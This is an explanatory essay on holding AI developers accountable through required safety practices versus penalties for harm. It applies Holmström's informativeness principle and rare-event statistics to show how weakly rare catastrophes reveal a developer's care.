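# Input-based and outcome-based accountability for AI safety when harms are rare

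## Inputs, outcomes and why rare AI harms make the choice hard

A company can be held accountable for safety in two basic ways. Input-based accountability covers what it does to prevent harm, such as the tests it runs, the controls it keeps and the procedures it follows. Outcome-based accountability covers the harm itself and leaves the company to decide how to avoid it. Most industries use both. A haulage firm, for example, has to limit its drivers' hours, and it also pays when one of its lorries hits somebody. Governments, customers and insurers now face the same choice with the companies that build advanced AI, but they have no record of the catastrophes they most want to prevent.

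Suppose a developer is about to release a new model, and a regulator fears that the model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. A thorough test for that ability would cost the developer money and delay the release by some weeks. The regulator can require the test and fine the developer for skipping it, whether or not an attack follows. Or it can leave testing to the developer's judgement and make the developer pay if an attack follows. The fine works only if the regulator knows that the test is worth running and can find out whether the developer ran it properly. Payment for harm doesn't require the regulator to know either of these things, but it depends on an attack happening, someone tracing the attack to the model, and the developer having enough money to pay.

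### Hidden care

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal is the party that wants care to be taken, here the regulator, though it could be a customer or an insurer. The agent is the party that takes care or fails to, here the developer. An input is something the developer does or spends for safety, whatever happens afterwards. An outcome is whether harm occurs, which depends on both care and chance.

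The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the scientific background to that year's Nobel prize in economics, sets out the standard model. The agent chooses an action *a*, which costs the agent *c(a)*. The principal receives a benefit

π = *b(a)* + ε,

where *b* rises with the action and ε is random noise that averages zero. For safety, read *a* as the amount of care and π as how well things turn out for everyone the technology could hurt. The developer bears the cost of care and other people enjoy most of the benefit, so a developer that looks only to its own accounts will take too little. Moral hazard is the name for this problem when, in addition, the principal cannot see how much care the agent took.

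If the principal could observe the agent's level of care, *a*, and write a contract on it, the problem would be easy. The principal would specify the right level of care and treat the agent better at that level than at any other, by enough that the agent would gain nothing from skimping. The agent's reward would not depend on luck. In the model, accountability for inputs is therefore ideal, and the only difficulty is the assumption that a contract can refer to care.

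The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives three reasons why it often cannot. The principal may be unable to observe the action, the principal may be able to observe it but not describe it fully in advance, or both parties may know what the agent did but a court has no way to verify it. The difference between observing and verifying matters a good deal for AI. A large customer whose engineers work alongside a developer's safety team may know that the team rushed an evaluation. The haste is then observable, but it is verifiable only if the customer could prove it to a court, a regulator or an auditor. That would take records, an agreed standard for a proper evaluation, and somebody competent to compare the two.

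When the principal cannot contract on the agent's care itself, it has to rely on signals. A signal is anything observed that may depend on that care, such as an accident, an audit finding or a test result. Everybody wants to avoid accidents, but as signals they have no special status. The informativeness principle, a 1979 result by the economist Bengt Holmström, addresses which signals belong in a contract.

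AI developers may have a moral hazard problem even though a company whose product causes a disaster will suffer too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, concludes that voluntary action by developers will not be enough. Its reasoning closely follows the moral hazard model. Harms fall on users and the wider community, while competition pushes the responsible companies away from precaution. For most of the risks surveyed, the experts placed primary responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies.

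The problem is also typically worse when strangers bear the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that people who insure against their own accidents still have a reason to be careful, because no policy compensates them for the pain. A company whose accidents happen to other people has no equivalent reason. A developer has a strong incentive to fix a model that wrecks its own internal systems, but if the same model helps criminals shut down a hospital, other people bear most of the loss. Developers may still take some care, but private and public interests only partly overlap. Governments regulate food companies for the same reason, even though those companies have obvious commercial reasons not to poison their customers.

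Lawyers and economists have debated for decades whether to use liability after harm or regulation before it. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four considerations that should decide the choice: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the parties could pay in full for the harm they do, whether they might escape suit, and what each system costs to administer. Its companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), formalizes some of these. In that model, regulation is limited by how little the regulator knows about the risk, and liability is limited because the parties may never face a claim or may be unable to pay it. Either can be better than the other, and using both is generally better than using one. The practical question for AI is therefore how much to rely on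 each.

### Three forms of rule

A regulator that wants to act before harm occurs still has several ways to write the rule. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort them by whether the rule applies to the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work.

A prescriptive rule applies at the acting stage. It specifies the actions a firm must take or the equipment it must use, as when the law requires a car maker to fit seat belts. Coglianese and Lazer call such rules technology-based. A performance-based rule applies at the output stage. It sets a required result and lets the firm choose the method. For example, a factory must keep its workers' exposure to a chemical below a set limit, but can do so by ventilation, masks or a change of process. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage. It requires the firm to identify its own hazards, write a plan for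 controlling them and, usually, follow the plan.

Food safety is the most familiar case of the management-based form. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. The plant charts its process from the arrival of food onward and identifies what could go wrong at each step. It then chooses the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, sets a limit for each, and decides how often to check. If a reading falls outside its limit, the plant has to find the cause, correct it and keep the affected product off the market. The plant keeps records throughout, and government inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples. The department does not set the limits or approve the plan beforehand, but it can find the plant in violation if the plan is inadequate. It can also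 do so if spoiled food leaves the plant, so the system includes an outcome rule.

Prescriptive and management-based rules both hold a firm to inputs, which the regulator chooses under the first and the firm chooses under the second. Performance-based rules are closer to outcomes, but they tend to measure something frequent that tracks the harm rather than the harm itself. In the chemical example, an inspector can measure the air in a factory on any working day, while the illness that the limit exists to prevent may appear twenty years later or not at all. A rule that no model may exceed a certain score on a test of hacking ability would also be performance-based, and it would be useful only to the extent that the score tracks real attacks.

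Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best form of regulation for an industry depends on what it costs the government to measure results and to find good methods. If the government can measure results cheaply, performance-based rules are attractive because each firm can look for the least expensive way to comply. If firms are similar and their technology changes slowly, the government can afford to find a good method once and prescribe it to everyone. The case for management-based rules is strongest when neither condition holds. This seems to be true of advanced AI, because the worst results are too rare to measure directly and methods change from one generation of models to the next. Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the argument to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They consider fixed regulatory guardrails unrealistic and propose a management-based approach instead.

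The argument is comparative, though, and rests partly on the weakness of the alternatives. Coglianese and Lazer themselves treat the benefits of management-based rules as potential. A firm knows more than its regulator about how to make its operations safe, but it may not want to use that knowledge for the public's benefit. Writing a plan takes little effort, and the law may not require the firm to carry it out. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but the firms have no legal duty to carry them out. California's SB 53 (2025), which covers the most advanced AI models, goes further by requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their own safety framework.

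### Inputs to safety and inputs to capability

The word "input" has a second use in AI policy that is easily confused with the first. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht argues that governments should stop regulating AI by its effects and turn to input-based policy, which focuses on the entities that build AI and the control of data, models and computing power. Most of these inputs help determine how capable a system becomes, and a developer can have plenty of them while taking no care over safety. Inputs to safety, by contrast, are things a developer does to make harm less likely, so a principal can sensibly reward them or punish their absence. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses nine such practices, including testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft, and monitoring for misuse.

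The law uses capability inputs to determine whom it covers. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. A developer can exceed either threshold without breaking the law, and staying below them isn't evidence of caution.

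Compute is a rough guide even for this limited purpose. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) illustrate the difficulties with SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that also set its threshold at 10^26 operations and that the governor vetoed in September 2024. They know of no research showing that models above that threshold are especially likely to be capable of catastrophe. The field was also changing around the time of the veto. OpenAI's o1 gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from extra computation when answering a question. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it beat many leading models at coding and mathematics.

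The operations are also hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed training run from an earlier checkpoint, and someone has to decide whether that computation counts. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, but its definition does not mention computation used to generate data. Companies would also have a reason to keep a model just under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather cover developers based on company characteristics, such as yearly spending on AI research or on compute. That may well be a better way to identify the right companies, but it does not settle what those companies should be accountable for.

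### How an AI harm can fail as evidence

A regulator could judge developers by outcomes alone if harms reliably showed how careful each developer had been. There is a reasonable case for relying more on outcomes. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that debate about responsible AI has focused too much on prevention, because AI systems behave in ways that emerge only in use and no list of precautions written beforehand can anticipate them all. This is a real weakness of rules about inputs, but the harms that worry regulators most can also be poor evidence of a developer's care, for reasons that have little to do with foresight.

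Some AI harms are so rare that a careful developer and a careless one may both go years without an accident and have the same record. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses nuclear energy as its model for rare but catastrophic risks. In that industry, the law relies on requirements for how operators organise themselves.

Other harms happen often enough, but their causes are too hard to identify. When a doctor uses an AI system and the patient gets worse, the cause may be the system, the doctor's reading of its advice, the way the hospital installed it, or the disease. Autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) make attribution harder. Leicht expects some of them to work for many users at once, or on instructions so vague that their actions cannot be attributed to any one person.

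Some harms would also be so large that a later penalty would be irrelevant. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) notes in a commentary that if an uninsurable catastrophe occurred, a judgment against the developer would be unenforceable.

These failures can occur separately or together. When an AI system occasionally misreads an X-ray, the harm is hard to attribute, but such errors are common enough to count and small enough to compensate. A cyberattack that shut down a national power grid could be rare and hard to trace to any one model, and the damage could far exceed what the model's developer could pay.

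## The informativeness principle: which signals belong in a contract

Accidents, audits and test scores can all be weak evidence of how careful a developer was. The principal has to decide which of these signals to use and how much weight to give each. The standard answer comes from *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979). *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship* (Shavell, 1979) independently proved half of the central result. Both papers compare a contract that depends only on the outcome with one that also uses imperfect information about what the agent did. The additional information improves the contract whenever it reveals something about the agent's action that the outcome does not, provided it costs nothing to collect and use.

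### A contract for hidden care

Holmström's model starts from the same hidden care *a*, with its cost *c(a)*. The principal sees only the outcome, now written *x*, and perhaps a further signal *y*, such as an audit report. Before the agent acts, the two parties agree on the payment *s(x, y)* that the agent will receive for each combination of outcome and signal. The principal keeps the rest, *x* − *s*. A penalty is a low payment, so the model treats a fine after an accident the same as a bonus lost because of one.

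The agent values the payment at *U(s)* and is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. The principal values what it keeps at *G(x − s)* and may or may not be risk-averse. Both know *f(x, y; a)*, the probability of each combination of outcome and signal at each level of care.

The principal wants the best contract it can get, subject to two constraints. The agent must expect to do at least as well as it could elsewhere, or it will not sign. The intended level of care must also be in the agent's own interest after it signs, because nobody can check how careful it is. If the principal could observe care, the second constraint would disappear and the parties would only have to share risk sensibly. If the principal is indifferent to risk and the agent dislikes it, the principal would then pay the agent a fixed amount whatever happens, which follows from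 what lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) call the Borch rule. But when care is hidden, a fixed payment gives the agent no reason to take it. The best contract is therefore a compromise in which the agent bears some bad luck so that it has a reason to be careful.

Holmström shows that the optimal payment satisfies

*G*′(*x* − *s*) / *U*′(*s*) = λ + μ · *f*ₐ(*x*, *y*; *a*) / *f*(*x*, *y*; *a*).

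On the left, *G*′ is the value of one more dollar to the principal and *U*′ is its value to the agent. The ratio rises with the agent's payment because each further dollar is worth less to the agent. The principal therefore pays the agent more for results with a higher right-hand side.

The term λ comes from the first constraint and reflects how much the principal has to offer before the agent will sign. It is the same for every result. The term μ comes from the second constraint, the need to motivate hidden care, and measures how much the principal would gain if that constraint were slightly looser. If μ were zero, the Borch rule would hold. Holmström proves that μ is always positive in this model, which means that even under the best available contract, the principal would like the agent to take more care.

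The remaining term, *f*ₐ/*f*, measures how strongly a result indicates the agent's level of care. *f* is the probability of the result and *f*ₐ is the rate at which that probability changes as care increases, so their ratio is a proportional change. Suppose that slightly more care would lower the chance of an accident from 20% to 19%. The chance of an accident falls by a twentieth of its original value, while the chance of no accident rises from 80% to 81%, or by an eightieth of its original value. An accident is therefore four times as strong a sign of too little care as a year without one is of enough care. The payment should differ from the fixed sum in proportion to this strength, after allowing for the agent's dislike of risk.

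A simpler version appears in Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture. The agent there is either careful or careless, and the principal is indifferent to risk. The condition becomes

1 / *U*′(*s*) = λ + μ(1 − *R*),

where *R* is a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the result is from a careless agent than from a careful one. If *R* is above one, the agent receives less than the fixed sum. If *R* is below one, it receives more.

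The principal designed the contract to make care worthwhile, so it can infer that the agent took care. Strictly, then, it has nothing to find out, even though the contract seems to weigh evidence as a court would. A careful developer that has an unlucky accident still has to pay, even though everybody can infer that it was careful. If the principal forgave the penalty whenever it made this inference, the developer would have no reason to be careful.

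### When a signal adds something

Holmström's Proposition 3 is the informativeness principle itself. A signal *y* is valuable, meaning that both parties can be strictly better off if the contract uses it, if and only if it is informative. It is uninformative when the probabilities split into two factors:

*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*; *a*).

Only *h* depends on care, and *h* does not contain the signal *y*, so anyone who already knows the outcome *x* learns nothing more about care from *y*. Statisticians therefore call *x* a sufficient statistic for care.

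The number of newspaper articles about an accident is an uninformative signal if it depends only on the accident. Careless developers may well attract more articles, because they have more and worse accidents, but someone who already knows exactly what happened learns nothing more about the developer's care from the count. A report by an engineer who visited the developer before the accident is informative if, among developers with identical accidents, careless ones tend to get worse reports.

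The first half of the proof covers a contract that uses *y* even though *y* is uninformative. For each outcome, the principal can replace the payments that vary with *y* with a single sum that gives the agent the same average satisfaction. The agent's incentives do not change, because the signal does not depend on care once the outcome is known. But the agent no longer bears the risk that *y* added, and a risk-averse agent will accept a lower average payment in return, so the principal pays less.

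Now suppose that *y* is informative but the agent's payment does not depend on it. For a given outcome, the principal can pay slightly more for signals that are relatively more likely when the agent takes more care, and slightly less for the others, keeping the agent's average satisfaction unchanged at the present level of care. Because the payment did not vary with *y* before, this small variation adds almost no cost of risk. Its effect on the incentive to take care is larger by comparison. The principal gains because it already wanted more care, and it can share that gain with the agent.

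In the second half of the proof, Holmström also shows that, under mild conditions, a contract that sorts the signal into just two categories improves on one that ignores it. A pass-or-fail audit may therefore be worth having even though it discards detail. The principle assumes, though, that the parties are free to choose the form of the payment. If the rules allow only a fixed tariff or a simple formula, an informative signal may not help.

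A signal can be useful even if it doesn't directly concern the agent's conduct. Holmström gives the example of a repairman whose care affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down, although a component outside his control can also fail. Knowing which component failed improves the contract. For the same running time, the repairman receives more if the fault was not his. His pay still rises with the running time in that case, because his own components lasted at least as long as the machine ran. For an AI developer, an investigation that traced a hospital accident to faulty installation would serve the same purpose.

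The record of other companies can help for a similar reason. Holmström notes in his Nobel lecture that their performance can reveal outside conditions that affected everyone. If criminals discover a technique that defeats every leading model's safeguards in the same week, the failure of one developer's safeguards is weaker evidence against that developer. The developer's contract should therefore take its competitors' results into account, even though it has no control over them. *How should performance signals affect contracts?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2022) presents a model in which signs that the whole industry is doing badly lower the result a manager must reach to be paid.

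### An accident and an audit

A small example shows how much a second signal can contribute. A hospital group hires a developer to run an AI system for a year. The chance of an accident is 20% if the developer is careful and 40% if it is careless. An auditor also inspects the developer's procedures, and the chance that the auditor finds a fault is 20% if the developer is careful and 60% if it is careless. For a given level of care, the audit result is independent of whether an accident occurs. These rates are much higher than anyone would accept in practice, but they keep the arithmetic short.

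Suppose the hospital group is indifferent to risk and the developer values a payment of *s* million dollars at 2√*s*. Taking care reduces that value by 3, and the developer will sign only if it expects a net value of at least 17. If the hospital group could observe whether the developer took care, it would pay a fixed $100 million on condition that the developer did so, since 2√100 − 3 = 17.

When a developer's care is hidden and the contract depends only on accidents, the best contract pays $132.25 million after a year without an accident and $16 million after a year with one. A careful developer receives $109 million on average. Of that, $9 million compensates it for the risk that bad luck will lower its pay.

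The contract that uses both signals looks quite different:

| Result | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Likelihood ratio *R* | Payment ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident, clean audit | 64% | 24% | 0.375 | 112.9 |
| No accident, fault found | 16% | 36% | 2.25 | 76.6 |
| Accident, clean audit | 16% | 16% | 1 | 100.0 |
| Accident, fault found | 4% | 24% | 6 | 25.0 |

The average payment to a careful developer falls to $101.5 million. This removes five-sixths of the extra cost of being unable to observe care, and the developer is no worse off because its payment depends much less on luck. An accident followed by a clean audit brings no penalty relative to the fixed sum of $100 million. A careless developer is twice as likely to have an accident and half as likely to have a clean audit, so the two results together are no evidence of whether the developer was careful. A fault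 found in a year without an accident, however, reduces the developer's payment considerably.

### Noise, damage and investigation

Holmström shows that when supervision is independent of the outcome for a given level of care, as the audit is in the example, it is informative whenever its results depend on care at all. So even "the most casual supervision" has value if it is free, however noisy it is. Adding a noisy signal does not make the contract worse, because the optimal payment gives it very little weight.

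The value of an informative signal can be tiny, however, and Proposition 3 does not quantify it. Suppose the auditor in the example found a fault 50% of the time with a careful developer and 51% of the time with a careless one. Adding this audit to the accident record would lower the average payment from $109 million by about $18,000. That saving would justify using the audit if it were free, but not paying an auditor's salary for it. Holmström qualifies his result by noting the costs of gathering information and of administering a more complicated contract. These costs matter for AI regulation, where each report on a long list of requirements could be informative and the list could still cost far more than it was worth.

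Holmström's Proposition 2, on insurance, shows when a company should not pay more for a more damaging accident. Suppose that care affects the probability of an accident, *p(a)*, but not its severity. The probability of an accident of a particular size is then *p(a)* multiplied by a term that does not contain care. That term cancels when we compute *f*ₐ/*f*, leaving *p*′(*a*)/*p*(*a*) for accidents of every size, so a large accident and a small one are equally strong evidence about care. If the insurer is also indifferent to risk, the best policy makes the customer pay a fixed deductible after any accident and covers the rest.

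In his Nobel lecture, Holmström gives the example of a burglary. Good locks make a break-in less likely, but the value of what the burglar takes is no evidence of how good the locks were. The theft of an AI model's weights could be similar. The developer's security affects whether thieves succeed, but the damage they then do may depend mostly on who they are. In that case, the penalty for losing the weights should be the same whether the thieves did nothing with them or caused a disaster. The penalty should still depend on the average damage from such thefts, because that determines how much security is worth having. Victims may need compensation in proportion to their losses, but the money does not all have to come from the developer.

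Proposition 2 would be a poor guide where care also limits the damage. A developer that monitors its systems and can quickly shut down a misbehaving agent will tend to have smaller accidents, so the size of an accident is evidence about its monitoring and should affect the penalty. The result also matters much less for a developer indifferent to risk, which cares about the average penalty but not how much it varies.

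Flat penalties also have a practical problem. Holmström points out that the insurer cannot enforce its ideal policy if it learns of losses only when the customer chooses to report them, because a customer with a loss smaller than the deductible will not report it. A developer facing the same penalty for trivial and serious accidents would similarly have a reason to hide the trivial ones, if it could.

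The last of the three results is that a signal remains informative even if the principal collects it only when the outcome is bad enough, which may save more money than the lost information is worth. Suppose the hospital group in the example audits only after an accident. If the developer is careful, the group will pay for an audit in one year out of five. The average payment to the developer is $102.1 million, compared with $101.5 million under yearly audits, so auditing after accidents captures more than nine-tenths of the benefit of auditing every year. If an audit costs more than about $0.8 million, auditing only after accidents is cheaper overall.

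Holmström also considers random checks. These are less effective in the example, where auditing one year in five at random, while still using the accident record, leaves the average payment at about $104.8 million. Random checks do better when an inspection reveals care very precisely. If it reveals care perfectly and penalties can be high enough, an arbitrarily small chance of inspection is sufficient.

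The case for auditing only after an accident assumes that the audit will be as accurate then as it would have been before. That may not be true if records have gone missing or if the auditor judges earlier decisions with hindsight. Waiting also makes the developer's incentives depend on whether it expects an accident, because without one it will not be audited.

### When an informative signal is worthless

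Holmström's proof relies on a simplification called the first-order approach. It checks only that the agent does not want to take slightly more or less care than intended, and assumes that this rules out larger deviations. The assumption often fails. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2019) examines how much of the principle still holds without this simplification.

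They find that a signal about small deviations may be useless if the agent is more tempted by a large one. In their example, the principal wants a manager to invest in a project within the company's expertise. The manager could instead shirk or pursue a pet project that is unlikely to succeed. A record of hours in the office would detect shirking. But if the pet project is the stronger temptation, the record has no value, because the manager will come to the office and work on the wrong project. The principal instead needs an audit of which project the money went to.

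AI developers could present the same difficulty. A log of the hours staff spend on a safety evaluation would help against a developer tempted to cut the evaluation short, but not against one tempted to run the full evaluation on an early version of a model and then release a later version. To guard against that, somebody would have to check that the evaluated and released versions match. A regulator therefore has to know how developers are likely to cut corners before it can say which records are useful.

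*The Generalized Informativeness Principle* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, contains an even simpler case. The agent chooses either full effort or none, because no payment could compensate it for anything in between. A signal that only helps distinguish full effort from nearly full effort is therefore worthless.

Even a signal that is informative about every possible deviation, which Chaigneau and colleagues call globally informative, may have no value in a contract. No signal is useful if the agent would take the desired care for a fixed payment. For example, a developer that already tests whether its model crashes, because customers would leave if it did, needs no additional incentive to run that test.

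A globally informative signal can also be useless in a contract when the agent has two equally tempting ways to be careless. In one example, only care takes effort. A careful agent produces a good outcome half the time, accompanied equally often by signal 0 and signal 1. Each careless action lowers the chance of a good outcome to three-eighths, one by making good outcomes with signal 1 rarer and the other by making good outcomes with signal 0 rarer. Paying more for signal 1 would discourage the first kind of carelessness but encourage the second by exactly as much, so the best contract ignores the signal.

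This exception depends on an exact balance, so almost any change to the probabilities or the costs restores the signal's value. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that, wherever care needs an incentive, globally informative signals have value in all but a measure-zero set of cases. They also show that the requirement cannot be weakened without assuming more about the agent's preferences. The qualification about temptations therefore matters more in practice.

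The principle is also harder to apply when the agent has more than one task. *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design* (Dye and Sridharan, 2005) studies an agent who must both work on a new project and announce honestly when it is finished. Whether a variable belongs in that contract depends on the severity of the incentive problem as well as on how informative the variable is. Developers are in a somewhat similar position when regulators depend on them both to take care and to report what they have done. Holmström later added that rewarding an easily measured task can draw effort away from one that is hard to measure, so a signal can be informative about one kind of care and still deserve little weight.

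The principle holds up better against the objection that developers know more about their models than regulators do. Holmström extends the analysis to an agent who learns something about how difficult the task is after signing but before choosing how much care to take. In this case, informative signals are still valuable except in coincidental cases, and uninformative signals still have no value.

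The principle also applies only to verifiable signals. Holmström observes, though, that employers often use information that no employment contract mentions, and suggests that concern for their reputation keeps them honest about it. A large customer might also act on such information by declining to renew its contract. A regulator that has to justify its penalties in court has less room to do so.

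### Why the principle favours both

The informativeness principle supports adding inputs to a contract based on outcomes, and also adding outcomes to a contract based on inputs. It is therefore not a reason to judge companies only by their conduct when accidents are poor evidence, though it is sometimes taken as one. In the hospital example, the audit is much the better signal. The average payment is $102.25 million with the audit alone, compared with $109 million with the accident record alone. Adding the accident record to the audit would still save the hospital group another $0.75 million, because the record contains some information that the audit does not. Poor evidence should therefore get a small weight, rather than none, if it is free.

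Inputs alone would be sufficient only if they fully revealed how much care a developer took, and a regulator can usually observe only part of that care. The regulator may be able to confirm that the developer ran the required tests, but not whether staff followed up on an odd result. An accident therefore still provides information about the care that the regulator couldn't observe.

Noise in outcomes therefore doesn't by itself justify using inputs *instead of* outcomes. One possible further reason is that outcomes can be expensive to assess, as when a court has to spend years deciding whether a particular model contributed to a cyberattack. But using inputs is expensive too, partly because someone has to find out which ones actually produce safety. Outcomes may well be cheaper to use in industries where accidents are common and easy to trace.

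The other possibility is a limit on penalties. The hospital group's accident-only contract works because it can reduce the developer's payment by more than $116 million after an accident. If the law or the developer's finances limited that reduction to $20 million, accidents would still be informative, but the contract could no longer make care worthwhile for the developer.

Limits on penalties matter even more if large developers are not very risk-averse, which is plausible for companies whose shareholders hold many different investments. Harris and Raviv (1979) find no gain from monitoring an agent that is indifferent to risk. The principal can make such an agent bear the whole outcome, and the agent will then choose the right level of care in its own interest. For safety, this means making the developer pay for all the harm it causes, without monitoring its procedures. Monitoring inputs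 may be unnecessary even if the developer is risk-averse. As Holmström recounts in his Nobel lecture, James Mirrlees showed that sufficiently harsh penalties for extremely bad results can, in some settings, motivate a risk-averse agent with almost no loss from the risk imposed on it. Neither result helps much when the developer cannot pay.

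## How much a rare accident, or its absence, reveals about care

The hospital group in the earlier example could expect an accident every few years. At that rate, one year's record is useful evidence of how careful the developer was, although an audit is better. The catastrophes that regulators fear from AI would be far rarer, so their absence is much weaker evidence of care.

### Two invented developers

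In an example with invented figures, a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a careless one has a 1% chance. A regulator oversees one developer, does not know which kind it is, and starts by thinking both kinds equally likely.

To update its belief, the regulator compares how probable the evidence is in each case. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99.9% if the developer is careful and 99% if it is careless. The odds that the developer is careful therefore rise from 1 to 99.9/99, or about 1.009, a probability of 50.2%. Each further clean year multiplies the odds by the same factor, so after ten clean years the probability is only 52.3%. A catastrophe in the first year would instead lower the odds from 1 to 0.1, because a careless developer is ten times as likely to cause one.

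The regulator could also send an auditor, who fails careless developers 80% of the time and careful ones 10% of the time. A careful developer is 4.5 times as likely to pass as a careless one, so a pass raises the regulator's belief that the developer is careful to 82%. About 166 years without an accident would raise it by the same amount.

| Evidence | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Likelihood ratio *R* | Belief that the developer is careful |
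|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clean year | 99.9% | 99% | 0.991 | 50.2% |
| Ten clean years | 99.0% | 90.4% | 0.913 | 52.3% |
| A catastrophe | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 9% |
| Audit passed | 90% | 20% | 0.22 | 82% |
| Audit failed | 10% | 80% | 8 | 11% |

A catastrophe and a failed audit are almost equally strong evidence of carelessness, but a regulator sees failed audits far more often. If a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, the regulator has a 45% chance of seeing it fail an audit, but only a 0.55% chance of seeing it cause a catastrophe in a given year. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence of care, because careless developers have such years almost as often as careful ones. After a decade, nine out of ten careless developers would still not have caused a catastrophe.

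If catastrophes are this rare, a clean year must be weak evidence of care. The regulator now believes there is a 50% chance that the developer is careful. Its expected belief at the end of the year must also be 50%, or it should change its mind now. A catastrophe would lower that belief by 41 percentage points but has only a 0.55% chance of happening, so the much likelier clean year can raise it by only about a quarter of a point. Because each clean year adds so little, a developer that had caused one catastrophe would need about 254 of them to return to even odds. An accident-only contract would have to put nearly all of its incentive into the penalty for a catastrophe, which may be more than the developer can pay.

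A clean record is more useful for detecting recklessness. If the careless developer had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, ten clean years would raise the regulator's confidence that the developer is careful to 74%. But ten clean years do little to distinguish a 1% yearly risk from a 0.1% one, and few people would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe every year.

The figures for the audit are more open to doubt, because there is no history of AI catastrophes against which to check how often careless developers pass. But the audit could be much less accurate and still reveal more than a year's accident record. If it failed 30% of careless developers and 20% of careful ones, a pass would raise the regulator's belief that a developer is careful to only 53%, but about 15 years without an accident would be needed to raise it as much. The audit would be useless only if careless developers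 passed as often as careful ones, as they might if the auditor looked only at paperwork.

The example also assumes that a developer never changes. In practice, it can decide each year how much care to take. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that new managers or competitors change its habits, leaving it equally likely to be careful or careless. The regulator's confidence that the developer is careful then settles at about 52%, however many years pass without an accident, because old evidence goes out of date as fast as new evidence arrives. Passing a fresh audit every year would keep that confidence above 90%.

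### The rule of three

A regulator may care more about showing that a developer's risk is below some limit than about sorting developers into two kinds. Statisticians use the rule of three for this. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If the event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

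*p* = −ln(0.05)/*n* = 2.996/*n*,

which rounds to 3/*n*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons use the rule of three when they have more than 30 cases. Some surgeons were claiming that nobody had died in their series of endoscopic operations, or even that there had been no complications. Under the rule, a surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a death can rule out only a death rate above about 3%. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in their trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

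A regulator would need about 3,000 developer-years without an AI catastrophe to show that the risk is below 0.1% a year. Ten developers would take 300 years to accumulate that many. After ten years without a catastrophe, they would have accumulated 100 developer-years, and the regulator's upper bound on the risk would be 3% a year, three times the risk of the careless developer in the example.

The risk could be far below 3%, because the bound is high only as a result of the short record. According to the guide to drug safety, the rule can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. The 95% figure means that if the risk were above the bound, a record this clean would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. It is not the probability that the risk is below the bound.

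To turn the record into a probability, the regulator has to combine it with its prior beliefs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should state those beliefs openly, and that "it is better to be candid than conservative". The paper's reason is that standard assumptions meant to be neutral can give conflicting answers when no events have occurred yet.

### Test miles and failure-free hours

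Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because their developers can count both miles and deaths. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. This is the rule of three again, with each mile as a trial. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

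That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing this with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. The death rate with human drivers had also fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles in about two decades, so the benchmark might change during the test.

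Larger fleets shorten the wait. At the same speed, 10,000 cars would cover the first 275 million miles in less than seven weeks. AI models have very large numbers of users, but this doesn't shorten the wait, because the target for catastrophes is more naturally a rate per year, whereas the target for cars is a rate per mile. If people use a model a hundred times as much, each use has to be a hundred times safer to keep the yearly risk at 0.1%, so the regulator still needs about 3,000 developer-years.

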